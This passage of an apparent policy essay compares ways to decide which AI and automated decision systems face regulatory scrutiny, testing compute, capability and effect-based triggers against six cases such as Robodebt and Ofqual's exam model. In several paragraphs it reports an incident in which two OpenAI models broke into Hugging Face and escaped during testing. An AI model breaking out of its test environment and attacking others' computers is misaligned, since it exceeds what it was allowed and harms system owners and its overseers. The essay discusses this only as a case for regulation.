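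| US "high-impact" AI | Federal agencies | No | Covered if the output is a principal basis |
| California's rules | Businesses under its privacy law | Yes | Not covered if the person is genuinely involved |

California requires the person who signs off to understand the output, weigh it against other information and have the power to change the result. But the business itself judges whether these requirements are met, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that they are.

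New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, and requires a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its tool outside the law has no audit to publish.

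### Six cases against five triggers

The table shows whether each kind of trigger would have selected the system for scrutiny, assuming the rule was in force at the time and applied to the organisation. The last column is based on a questionnaire like Canada's.

| Case | Compute above 10^25 | Capability threshold | EU definition alone | EU definition and use list | Effect-based questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
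| Robodebt | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| England's exam model | No | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| Dutch student finance profile | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| MiDAS | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | Probably | Probably | Yes | No | No |

It is uncertain whether the exam model is covered because the word "infers" is open to interpretation. Ofqual wrote the formula by hand, but it relied on national data about how earlier results predict later ones. A lawyer could call that either a statistical model that learned from data or a simple calculation with averages. Rotterdam's model clearly learned, so the remaining doubt is whether choosing whom to investigate counts as evaluating eligibility for a benefit, the listed use. Robodebt gets only a "probably" in the last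 column because Canada has an exclusion for calculations.

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was "even more capable". OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and both could have been above 10^25 operations but below California's threshold of 10^26. A threshold for hacking ability would probably have covered them too, but the models escaped during testing, so a threshold that depended on test results might have applied too late.

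The questionnaire doesn't cover the incident because the models weren't making a decision about anyone, and because Canada excludes systems in test environments. That exclusion is reasonable for a benefits calculator, which can't hurt anybody until an agency connects it to real claims, but not for a model that can attack other people's computers during a test.

The table's mix of cases favors the questionnaire, so its top score of five cases out of six is not a good reason to rank it first. Five of the six cases involve a public body judging individuals, which is the kind of decision the questionnaire was designed for. A table with one benefits scandal and five escaped models would give the opposite ranking.

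All six cases are also famous because something went wrong, so they can show when a trigger misses a harmful system but not when it flags a harmless one. A rule that flagged every computer program would get a yes in all six.

The New South Wales study gives some idea of how common false alarms might be, because its systems weren't chosen for having failed. Its six signs of elevated risk flagged 49 of 113 systems. If three of the 113 went on to do serious harm and all three were among the 49, 94% of the flags would still be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to an afternoon's work, but not if it leads to a year's.

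### Vague questions and interested answers

Critics say, with some justification, that nobody can predict how effect-based rules will apply. A developer can count operations, but the two researchers in New South Wales often disagreed about whether a system was risky. Canada's guide also makes very fine distinctions. The directive does not cover sorting applications by age and province, but it does cover sorting them by complexity using criteria that a machine worked out.

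Examples make vague criteria clearer only up to a point. The European Commission is filling its draft guidelines with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk, and warns that the list isn't exhaustive. Factual questions are a better remedy, because an auditor can check whether the agency can stop a payment before anyone looks at the reply, while people can argue over whether an impact is "high". Most of the seven criteria can be written as factual questions. Criteria that don't concern effects can be vague too, as the arguments over "infers" show.

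The more serious objection is that officials assess their own systems. A better questionnaire won't stop those who are prepared to lie about a system they want, as some Robodebt officials were. But it can put the lie in a public document, where someone who received a false debt could compare it with what happened.

Random checks would help more. If an outside auditor rescored 5% of all assessments each year, a department that understated the risk of ten systems would have about a 40% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95^10). At 20%, the chance would be about 89%. The checks would discourage understatement only if a department lost something when caught, such as the right to assess its own systems.

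### The cost for small systems

Law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU's demands on high-risk AI are excessive and that the July 2026 amendments allowed more time without fixing this. If she is right about neural networks, applying the same requirements to every points table would make the problem worse.

The time an agency spends on assessments depends mostly on whether it screens systems first. Suppose a government has 1,000 systems and its assessments take about as long as those in New South Wales. Assessing every system in full, at 40 hours each, would take 40,000 hours. Screening every system for 15 minutes and then fully assessing the riskiest 10% would take 4,250 hours.

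Canada instead reduces the work by excluding some programs from the questionnaire, such as spam filters, checks for empty fields and price calculators. This saves time on thousands of trivial programs, but officials have to decide what is trivial before anyone has asked about the effects. Asking a few short questions about every program would be safer than broadly exempting calculations. Robodebt could have qualified for that exemption, but the officials running it would have struggled to answer a question about what happened to people who didn't reply.

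### Models without a fixed use

Effect-based rules attach duties to each use of a model, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that points visitors to government websites. The same model could run both chatbots, and its developer couldn't complete the directive's questionnaire for either.

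The usual reply is that whoever deploys a model should be responsible for its effects. This works for the officer's chatbot because the department knows which decisions the chatbot supports and can test it on old files. But deployers are poorly placed to deal with dangers that come with the model itself. A department can't find out whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, and no department had started using the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

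### One trigger or two

The best argument for a single trigger is that it would leave no gaps. Every organisation would answer the same questions about how many people its system could hurt, how badly, and how hard the damage would be to undo. A welfare agency would write about false debts and a frontier laboratory about cyberattacks. Lawyers couldn't exploit differences between two sets of rules, and legislators would have to compare the two kinds of harm openly instead of passing a separate law for each, with a separate lobby behind it.

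AIGS Canada says in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the directive leaves critical gaps for advanced AI in federal institutions. The group wants continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run, and compares these to safeguards in nuclear power and aviation. These measures would strengthen the government's oversight of the AI it uses, but they wouldn't apply to a laboratory that is still training a model.

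A broader law could include the laboratory, but to say how badly a model could hurt people, the laboratory would have to test what the model can do. Before training, it would have to guess from the compute or from the previous model. The single question would then, in effect, still contain a compute threshold and a capability threshold. The welfare agency would use neither threshold and would look at its appeal procedure instead.

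The case for two triggers starts from this difference in evidence. An agency can find out how often its software is wrong by checking files it already has. No disclosure law was needed to discover that averaging a casual worker's income gives the wrong answer. Evidence about frontier models is scarce, and the companies hold much of the expertise. Ziosi presents California's SB 53 as a way to produce more of that evidence, by making developers disclose how they manage risk and letting public bodies verify those disclosures.

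The timing of harm also differs. A frontier model can do damage before release, when only its developer can act, whereas a benefits system does its damage after launch, through letters, deadlines and deductions that only the agency controls. If the agency builds its system on a frontier model, both triggers should apply, each to the party that can address the danger. The developer tests for hacking, and the agency checks whether it is refusing people who qualify.

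Using two triggers has drawbacks. Some organisations would face both sets of duties, and each trigger would add its own false alarms. Politicians might also pass the law about frontier models, which gets more attention, and never pass the other one. Australia has been considering a framework for automated government decisions since 2023.

On balance, the argument for using two criteria is stronger, provided that meeting either one is enough to bring a system under scrutiny. A compute or capability threshold combined with an effect-based questionnaire would probably have covered all six cases in the table, which no single column does. Both can go in one law, as in the EU's AI Act, which has a compute threshold for models and a list of uses for systems. Robodebt would escape that Act because it falls outside the definition of AI, which a system must meet before the list applies.

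Even two triggers would miss some harmful systems. A small chatbot that gives a million people bad medical advice may fall far below 10^25 training operations and have no dangerous skill, and it doesn't make decisions about people. A threshold based on the number of users, like the one in the EU's rules for large online platforms, would catch it, but only after many people had taken the advice.
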